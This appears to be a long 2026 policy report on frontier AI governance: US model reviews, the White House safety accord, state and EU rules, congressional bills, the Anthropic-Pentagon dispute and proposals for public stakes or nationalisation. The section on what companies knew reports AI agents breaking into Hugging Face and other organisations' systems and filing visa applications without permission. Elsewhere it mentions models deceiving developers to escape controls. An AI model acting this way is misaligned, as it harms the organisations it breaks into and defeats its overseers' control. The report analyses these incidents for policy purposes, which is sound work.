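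The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from this sequence that the review is voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same view in June. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies got early access to new models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. ChinaTechNews republished the CNBC story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

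The official may be right about the law. Just Security points out that a compulsory permit would need a basis in statute, and that courts would quickly block one without it. But a court can't rule on a request that a company accepts, and a company has a strong reason to accept if it has just seen a rival lose market access. The process then works like a licence, but without the usual published standard, deadline or right of appeal.

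The administration reportedly completed the details of the framework in early August but kept them confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted on 13 October that they were still secret, so outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered. As an example of why this matters, Conner's Center for American Progress article says officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but outsiders couldn't detect it if they had.

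Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and attackers learn from it. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing partners or the procedure for a disagreement.

### The accord and its deadlines

Under the White House accord of 29 September, companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent board committee receives the results. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

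Companies don't have to publish the audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Two companies could therefore both report a successful audit after very different examinations.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton has since called the government "the cop on the beat" and said the task force was considering compulsory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due around early February 2027.

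The companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA reports that they will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. There is no penalty for missing either deadline.

### One model in Washington, Albany and Brussels

Suppose an American company with $5 billion in annual revenue trains a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It plans to share the model with selected partners on 1 March 2027 and release it publicly on 1 April. The company's own tests suggest that the model can break into hospital networks.

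The company can ask the NSA whether the model is covered and give officials access from 30 January. If they still have doubts on 1 March, the June order gives them no power to block the model's release. They could ask the company to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6, and that might delay the release by a few weeks. The Commerce Department could also try export controls again. An export-control directive could take the model off the market overnight, although the company could challenge it in court.

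New York officials receive an AI company's framework and its report on the model, and can compare the two. They can't block the model's release. If the company lies to them or fails to report an incident, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million over a first violation.

The AI Office in Brussels should hear about the model before April, because the company must notify it within two weeks of learning that the training will pass 10^25 operations. The Office can then start asking questions, but the company doesn't need its permission to launch. To have the model withdrawn, the Commission would probably demand documents, evaluate the model and then talk to the company. If that took three months, the withdrawal would come in July. Open-weight models usually lag by about four months, so one of similar ability would appear in August. European hospitals would have gained one month, plus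 the benefit of any preparations they had made after the warning.

A withdrawal would work quite well with this closed model because the company can switch off access, which it couldn't do with an open-weight model. The company could avoid the European process by not selling in Europe, but criminals elsewhere could still use the model against European hospitals.

Only the federal government could realistically stop this launch before it happened, but the powers it would use are the least clearly defined of the three. The EU has the clearest written power to remove a model but would probably use it only after release.

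### What companies and governments knew in 2026

Disclosure rules assume that the developer knows what its models have done, an assumption that failed in July 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have set a deadline of 23 July, ten days after the attack ended.

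Other cases took longer to become public. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, and the public learned about them in October. By the end of September, Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. PYMNTS reports that some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into never noticed.

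Governments knew less than the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the companies had been filing incident reports but that the Commission had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. Rules that require companies to report incidents therefore also need to require them to monitor their agents, because a company that monitors less closely will have fewer incidents to report.

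The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting one. SB 53 counts a loss of control as critical if it causes death or injury. It also covers catastrophic harm, theft of a model's weights that leads to injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a company's network without hurting anyone may fit none of these. The summer's break-ins were valuable as warnings because nobody died, and a rule aimed at catastrophes can miss such warnings. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, concludes that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and wants compulsory ones, along with powers to investigate serious incidents and to see how companies use models internally.

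### Three bills in Congress

Congress hadn't passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, but members had become much more willing to propose one that gave the government real powers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced in July, would require developers to keep a working way to shut their systems down, without which a stop order would be of little use.

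*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model |
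| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve the model first |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, which goes beyond oversight. The emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow more than twentyfold in that time.

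Trump could veto any of these bills, since he has ruled out federal regulation of AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the Democrats will need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, based on the seat counts in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). SAFE has one Republican sponsor. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for agreement between the parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Incident reporting looks like the easiest part to pass, since Clayton is already considering it.

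### Small firms and outdated thresholds

The revenue thresholds in California and New York exempt small companies from the main duties. This largely addresses the objection, often made by opponents of regulation, that it favours large companies because they can spread the cost over more sales. Without a threshold, if compliance required lawyers and engineers costing $2 million a year, it would take 0.4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million but 20% at one that earns $10 million.

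Revenue thresholds create a different problem, though, because they can exempt a small company that publishes a dangerous model. The European rules have no such threshold, so they cover more developers but also burden more small ones. Regulators could exempt small companies from paperwork but still require them to test any model that exceeds a capability threshold.

Computing thresholds also go out of date. If software efficiency triples each year, a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 10^25 in two years, which is below the American thresholds. Meanwhile, more harmless models will exceed 10^26 as computing gets cheaper. The EU can adjust more easily because the Commission can amend its threshold and can designate a model as risky for other reasons. In California, a state department recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them.

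The June order avoids the problem by testing what a model can do. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the order's benchmark as the foundation that a compulsory system would need. But the benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that is useful for making a biological weapon could still fall outside the order.

### Who examines the examiners

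An auditor paid by the developer it audits has a reason to be lenient. Good evidence for this comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment that assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants they audited then cut emissions.

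The White House accord uses the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An AI audit is also harder to recheck than a pollution reading, because auditors have no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe. Random assignment and central payment would still be cheap improvements. California's legislators have proposed others. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would have auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. That defence would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

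Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can see models before anyone else uses them. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators on these terms in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised to match him, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). A company can end a voluntary arrangement just when the evaluators find something serious. Under the SAFE draft, the evaluators would work for the government and so would not depend on company fees, though people who spend years inside a company may still come to share its views.

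Governments need their own experts even if outsiders do most of the testing, because someone has to judge the results. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the task force, says the government won't simply "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Yet the administration has cut a third of the staff at CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency that shares responsibility for the June review, and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that the Treasury, which seems to be filling the gap, lacks the necessary expertise.

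The EU's AI Office was due to gain 38 people as enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. That is about one for each company that received a request about training data. In May the Commission still relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. It has since gained the legal right to evaluate the models and is building secure facilities to do so, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

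A shortage of experts is a stronger objection to licences than to incident reports, because ten specialists can read reports and investigate the worst cases but can't properly examine every model.

### When will a government restrict a release?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked the LEAP panel when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

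Some expected an early restriction, citing Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and the Commission's coming powers under Article 93. Others expected a late one because they thought companies would hold back dangerous models voluntarily, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it.

Two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this, because Anthropic had already released the models. GPT-5.6 came closer to counting, because the government asked OpenAI to limit the initial release, and OpenAI complied within three weeks of the survey's end. Experts had given such a restriction a one-in-four chance by 2028, and it has already happened if a request that a company feels unable to refuse counts. A binding order may take years, partly because governments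 can get what they want by asking.

The panel also gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, they think it is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31% by that date. The experts therefore think that by the mid-2030s, a government restriction on a release is considerably more likely than an AI disaster of that size.

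## Contracts, public shareholdings and legal compulsion

Even without a licensing law, a government can influence a private developer by buying its products on terms the government sets, owning some of its shares, supplying computing, export permits or other things it needs, or ordering it to serve national defence. Officials in Washington tried, threatened or discussed each of these in 2025 and 2026.

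### A prediction from 2024

In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis predicted that the United States would gain control of frontier AI gradually, which it called soft nationalisation. It argued against the idea of a new Manhattan Project that would gather all frontier research into one public programme. The group reasoned that officials would want more control as AI became more important to military power, but that taking over companies worth more than $1 trillion each would meet enormous legal and political resistance. A government that mainly wants to improve its cyber defences, or to keep a technology from China, can do so without owning the companies.

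The group listed thirteen sets of tools, including limits on a developer's customers, security rules for its staff and public shareholdings. It expected officials to combine them as threats arose and to take full ownership only as a last resort. One reader objected that the obstacles to a takeover would seem minor to a government alarmed about superintelligence. The group replied that even then, government involvement would probably grow over two to five years.

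Much of this has happened. By late 2026 the government was reviewing new models, had used export controls to take two of them off the market and had discussed buying shares, though it did not run any of the leading developers. But the prediction listed thirteen sets of tools and gave no probabilities, so almost any increase in government activity would fit it. The group also predicted, more specifically, that Washington would by default avoid steps that held back American AI research. That is hard to reconcile with the June suspension of Fable 5, or with the Pentagon's attempt in February to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

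### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The dispute over its use began with two limits in Anthropic's usage policy, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked the model to do, and it couldn't alter the model or switch it off once the Pentagon had it. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance while the limits were in place, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

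That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and told him that Anthropic's concerns were understandable but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

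Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive defence contracts. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security.

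Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban covered Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. A day later the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote that "we are very close here".

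Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results:

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: designation blocked for the time being | 8 April: designation stays in force during the case |
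| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Early December | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The California judge, Rita Lin, blocked the government's measures in March. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to another supplier (Lin, 2026). The D.C. Circuit declined to intervene during a war. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

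In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memorandum. The Pentagon had dropped its claim that Anthropic could get into deployed models through a back door, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose inner workings are opaque, so its only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company.

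The appeals court applied the other law, whose broader wording does not require hostile intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing further to the model. It also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand did no harm.

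The majority relied on two incidents, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. What appear to be the same events sound much less serious in the California order. In its account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive made a remark to a contractor, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to how the military had used its tools.

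National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that, after this ruling, the government could use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with military needs. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, who was in the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is opaque in this way, and every one sometimes refuses requests. If opacity and occasional refusals are enough to justify a designation, the secretary can choose which developer to exclude.

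On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No decision on the request had been reported by 3 December. Until the court decides, military contractors must remove Claude from their work if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

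Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, yet it completed the largest share sale in history in November. Losing the Pentagon as a customer is therefore not enough to force a company this rich to give in. Hegseth's wider ban, which the California court has blocked, would have been much more dangerous because Anthropic could not train or run its models without its computing suppliers.

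### Who should decide on military use

The Pentagon bases its argument on democratic authority, since Americans elect the president, not Amodei, to command the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that the military can't plan properly if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. There is some evidence of this problem. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit, and a commander under missile attack can't wait for such a call to be answered.

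Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but gave a separate reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and a developer may know this better than a buyer. On surveillance, it argued that the law did not yet account for what AI can do. For example, a model could combine millions of location records, which may each reveal little, into a detailed account of one person's life. A promise to obey the law offers little protection if the law was written before this was possible. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

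Both arguments are sound within limits. The Pentagon shouldn't have to buy a product on terms it considers dangerous, and a company shouldn't have to sell one for a use it thinks will kill the wrong people. If they can't agree, they can stop doing business, and Hegseth himself said that many other suppliers were available. The argument about democratic authority justifies changing suppliers, but not trying to ruin the previous one.

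The Pentagon would find it harder to part ways with a developer if every capable developer imposed the same limits. Because there are so few frontier developers, a handful of contracts could then determine what the American military may do with AI, and voters would have no say. Congress could avoid this by writing its own rules on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. In July 2026 a defence spending bill included language that would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for refusing contract terms. That language would leave open what the military may do with models from companies that accept its terms.

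### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk but did not carry out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act. The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before its other orders. A company that wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, and an individual can be imprisoned for up to a year. The Act also lets the government collect information from companies and pay them to expand production. In March 2020 Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators.

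A ventilator is a physical product with a specification, and the order to make one didn't require General Motors to give up any principle. An order to an AI developer could demand several quite different things, some much further from the Act's usual purpose than others:

| What the government might order | How it compares with past use | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity for military users before commercial customers | Close to an ordinary priority order | Little, apart from how much capacity the government could take |
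| The existing model without limits on its use | The product stays the same, but the terms change | Whether a company can insist on its own terms |
| A retrained model that refuses fewer requests | A new product | Whether the Act can compel a company to create it, and whether that would violate free speech |

The Commerce Department's rules normally let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could argue that its usage limits are regular terms. The government could reply that terms of sale mean price and delivery, and that limits Anthropic negotiated with one customer aren't regular. Courts don't seem to have settled this question for AI.

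The order Hegseth threatened would have changed the legal position more than the software. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits, so the Pentagon could already have ignored them if it was willing to break the contract. But an order to retrain Claude would need cooperation from engineers, who might resign and who would know far better than any official whether they had done the work well.

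Threatening to use the Act may be more useful to the government than issuing an order, because courts can't rule on a demand that a company accepts. The same applies to the voluntary review of new models.

### What a public stake would be worth

OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, as Kalash notes. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI). In June Trump said his team would "look into" a public stake, which he called "a partnership with the American public". Asked about the overlap with Sanders, he said his voters' economic views and the senator's "aren't that far apart", Buntz reports.

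At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $70 billion. If the government sold the stake and divided the money equally among the United States' roughly 340 million residents, each would get a one-time payment of about $206.

| Stake | Value | Per resident, if sold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $206 |
| 50% of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $700 billion | $2,060 |
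| 50% of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion and of Anthropic at $1.75 trillion | $1,575 billion | $4,630 |
| 5% of OpenAI if its value rises tenfold | $700 billion | $2,060 |

The larger figures are too high, because nobody could sell half of OpenAI without driving down the price. A fund could instead keep the shares and pay out a little each year, roughly as Alaska does with investments from its oil revenue. If it paid out 4% of a $70 billion stake, each resident would get about $8 a year. OpenAI spends far more than it takes in, so for now the fund would have to sell shares to pay even that.

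These figures also assume that the government gets the shares for free. Buntz cites a press report that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about buying shares. If the government pays $70 billion for shares worth $70 billion, the public gains nothing unless the investment earns a return.

The best financial argument for a public stake is that it works like insurance. If AI replaces much human labour, wages may fall while the value of AI companies rises sharply, and people who own no shares would be worst off. The stake would then be worth most when people most needed it. But with a 5% stake, even a tenfold rise in value would give each person only about $2,000, which wouldn't replace much of the wages lost.

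Kalash also argues on political grounds that a share in the profits would give citizens something in return for the trust AI companies are asking for, since their systems may affect schools, courts and hospitals. But people who distrust the companies may care more about who makes the decisions, and a passive stake wouldn't change that. Kalash adds that giving up a few per cent may be cheaper for a company than strict regulation or a forced break-up. That explains why a company might offer shares, and it gives the public a reason to be suspicious of the offer.

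### Objections to public shareholding

When a state regulates a company it partly owns, its conflict of interest grows with the size of its stake. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a government with a 5% stake would lose $7 billion, and one with a 50% stake would lose $70 billion. A stake large enough to matter to households would therefore also matter to the officials deciding on the rule.

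Supporters can reply that the government already profits from companies, because it takes 21% of their taxable profits in federal tax, and has still managed to regulate banks and carmakers. But that tax applies to every company, whereas shares in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to prefer OpenAI to its rivals. If a fund owned the same percentage of every frontier developer, it would have less reason to favour any one developer, though it would still gain from lenient rules for all of them.

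Another worry is that if citizens own part of OpenAI, lenders may assume the government won't let it fail. They would then lend it more money on easier terms, and the company could take bigger risks. Kalash wants the government to rule out an automatic rescue in advance, but that may not convince lenders. The government had never formally guaranteed the debts of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but it rescued them when they were close to collapse in 2008.

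Foreign customers might also go elsewhere. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, predicted in June that "nobody is going to trust" an American AI company partly owned by the government. He compared this distrust with American distrust of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of an AI start-up, thought that even without public shareholdings, the growing link between AI and national security could lead European companies and governments to prefer Mistral, a French developer.

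Marcus's comparison suggests that control matters more than ownership. Huawei says its employees own it, and American officials distrust it mainly because of Beijing's power over Chinese companies. Washington suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June, and didn't need shares in the company to do so. A careful foreign customer would therefore have reason to worry even if AI companies stayed fully private, though public shareholdings might increase that worry.

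Kalash's safeguards are meant to deal with most of these problems. He would limit the public fund's votes and keep ministries that regulate or buy AI from having any part in running the fund. The fund would preferably have no seats on company boards, and any directors it did appoint would be independent and have a purely financial role. The company would get no exemption from competition, liability or safety law and no advantage in bidding for public contracts. Where the state provided money or computing, it could also ask for a guarantee that important public services would keep running, and for a third party to hold copies of safety documents in case the company failed.

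These rules would stop a minister from using shareholder votes to change a model's answers. They would do less to stop a president from pressing regulators to be lenient with the companies in the fund so that it does well. A more passive stake is safer, but it does less about any problem except the distribution of money.

### Public computing and export support

Governments also gain influence by providing things developers need. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a research platform. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that agreed to take part. The government gets help with scientific problems, and the companies gain experience with data and equipment that few others have.

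Such programmes give officials little control over how the companies train their models, because the leading developers pay for most of their own computing. Disputes elsewhere in government can also disrupt the programmes. After Trump's order in February, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, although Anthropic's dispute was with the Pentagon.

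Kalash gives several examples of what governments elsewhere provide:

| Place | What the state provides | What it may get in return |
|---|---|---|
| India | Public money and computing through the IndiaAI Mission | Reportedly a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian developer |
| European Union | Help in raising capital for large computing centres, which it calls AI factories and gigafactories | Less dependence on foreign computing |
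| Gulf states | Money from sovereign wealth funds | Shares, and an AI industry at home |

India can ask Sarvam for shares because the company benefits from public computing, whereas an American offer of computing would matter much less to OpenAI or Anthropic. Gulf states can invest directly in the leading developers. Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024, so a foreign government already has a financial interest in an American frontier developer.

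Washington can also help the leading developers sell abroad. In mid-November the administration was preparing to name more than two dozen American companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as AI "national champions". They could get faster export licences, government support for their work overseas and access to federal financing, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*. The aim is to sell American chips and models as packages, so that foreign buyers choose them over Chinese ones.

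Under this plan, the government would promote Anthropic abroad as a national champion while its defence department excluded the company as a supply-chain risk. National-champion status could also give officials influence over other matters. A company that depends on fast export licences has a reason to agree when the government asks it to delay a model or drop a usage limit, even if nobody mentions the licences.

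## State-run development, from nationalisation to a joint international project

Under state-run development, people who answer to the state decide which models to train and when to stop. A government that buys models, holds shares or issues priority orders still leaves the training to a company. The four main designs for state-run development differ most in what happens to the work of other developers.

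| Design | Who owns it | Who commands it | Private frontier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of existing companies | The state | Managers whom the government appoints | Continues at companies the state hasn't taken |
| New national laboratory | The state | A public agency | Continues alongside the laboratory |
| One centralised national project | The state, or companies under contract to it | The government, perhaps through a special board | Stops, or needs permission |
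| Joint international project | Member states and perhaps private investors | A council in which members vote | Stops above a set size in member states |

The mildest form of state-run development is a new public laboratory. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, as Schneier and Sanders note in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026). None of these is among the leading developers. A public laboratory could build models that companies have little commercial reason to build, but it would not make the companies safer, because they would carry on as before.

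A centralised project needs a way to stop other developers, but it doesn't have to own them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. Read literally, the Act might let a government project take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. People disagree about whether that would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

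### Different reasons to nationalise

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the state to take over AI companies because he thinks AI is dangerous and its owners are untrustworthy. He calls it a "sovereignty question" and says the owners should get nothing. He objects to a bill drafted by Anthropic under which, by his account, regulators would step in only if a model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. He adds that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud.

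Schneier and Sanders would have the state nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors abandoned them. They think the companies do useful work that may never be profitable, because a model loses its value within months and competitors give similar ones away. The research would move to national laboratories, the data centres would become public utilities, and staff would receive civil-service pay.

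These two groups of nationalisation supporters would run the companies in nearly opposite ways. Schneier and Sanders want open models that serve the public. Ackerman says AI is a weapon of mass destruction, and if that is right, opening it to everyone would be reckless. A political majority for nationalisation could therefore split as soon as it had to decide who may use the models.

Schneier and Sanders's condition has not been met. Anthropic completed its record share sale three months after their essay appeared. OpenAI is a likelier candidate, but its shortfall this year is $45 billion, more than a fifth of the $200 billion in research and development that Schneier and Sanders say Congress oversees. The state would have to spend far less than OpenAI does or find a lot of new money.

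Executives have also talked about nationalisation, mostly as something that might happen to their companies. Altman said in March, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, that AGI might be better as a government project. The journalist Casey Newton, quoted in Futurism, thought Altman did not want a takeover, at least not yet. Alex Karp had warned that companies would provoke one if they threatened white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military.

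### The argument for one national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known case for a national project in June 2024. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thinks the result might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing more than literal nationalisation. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

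1. Superintelligence needs security that companies can't provide.
2. Competing companies will cut corners on safety.
3. Decisions of this size need public authority.
4. So the state should run development.

The premise about security has good support. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, RAND also found that stopping a determined state may be impossible without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and asserts that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer.

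But a government can help protect a company without running it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that the US government could provide strong security to several developers or require them to have it. It also predicts that a single project would be harder to steal from but a more attractive target.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose three companies each have a 20% chance of having a frontier model stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Government help that cut each company's risk to 8% would reduce the combined risk to 22%. A single project with the same protection would have an 8% risk, but if more determined attacks tripled that to 24%, the risk of theft would be slightly higher than with three well-protected companies. Comparing the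 project with today's poorly protected companies therefore overstates its advantage.

The premise about competition is that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. A single project would end the race among Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. Forethought replies that regulation could slow the race too. Competition also has some benefits, since it gives companies reasons to examine one another's models and publish safety research.

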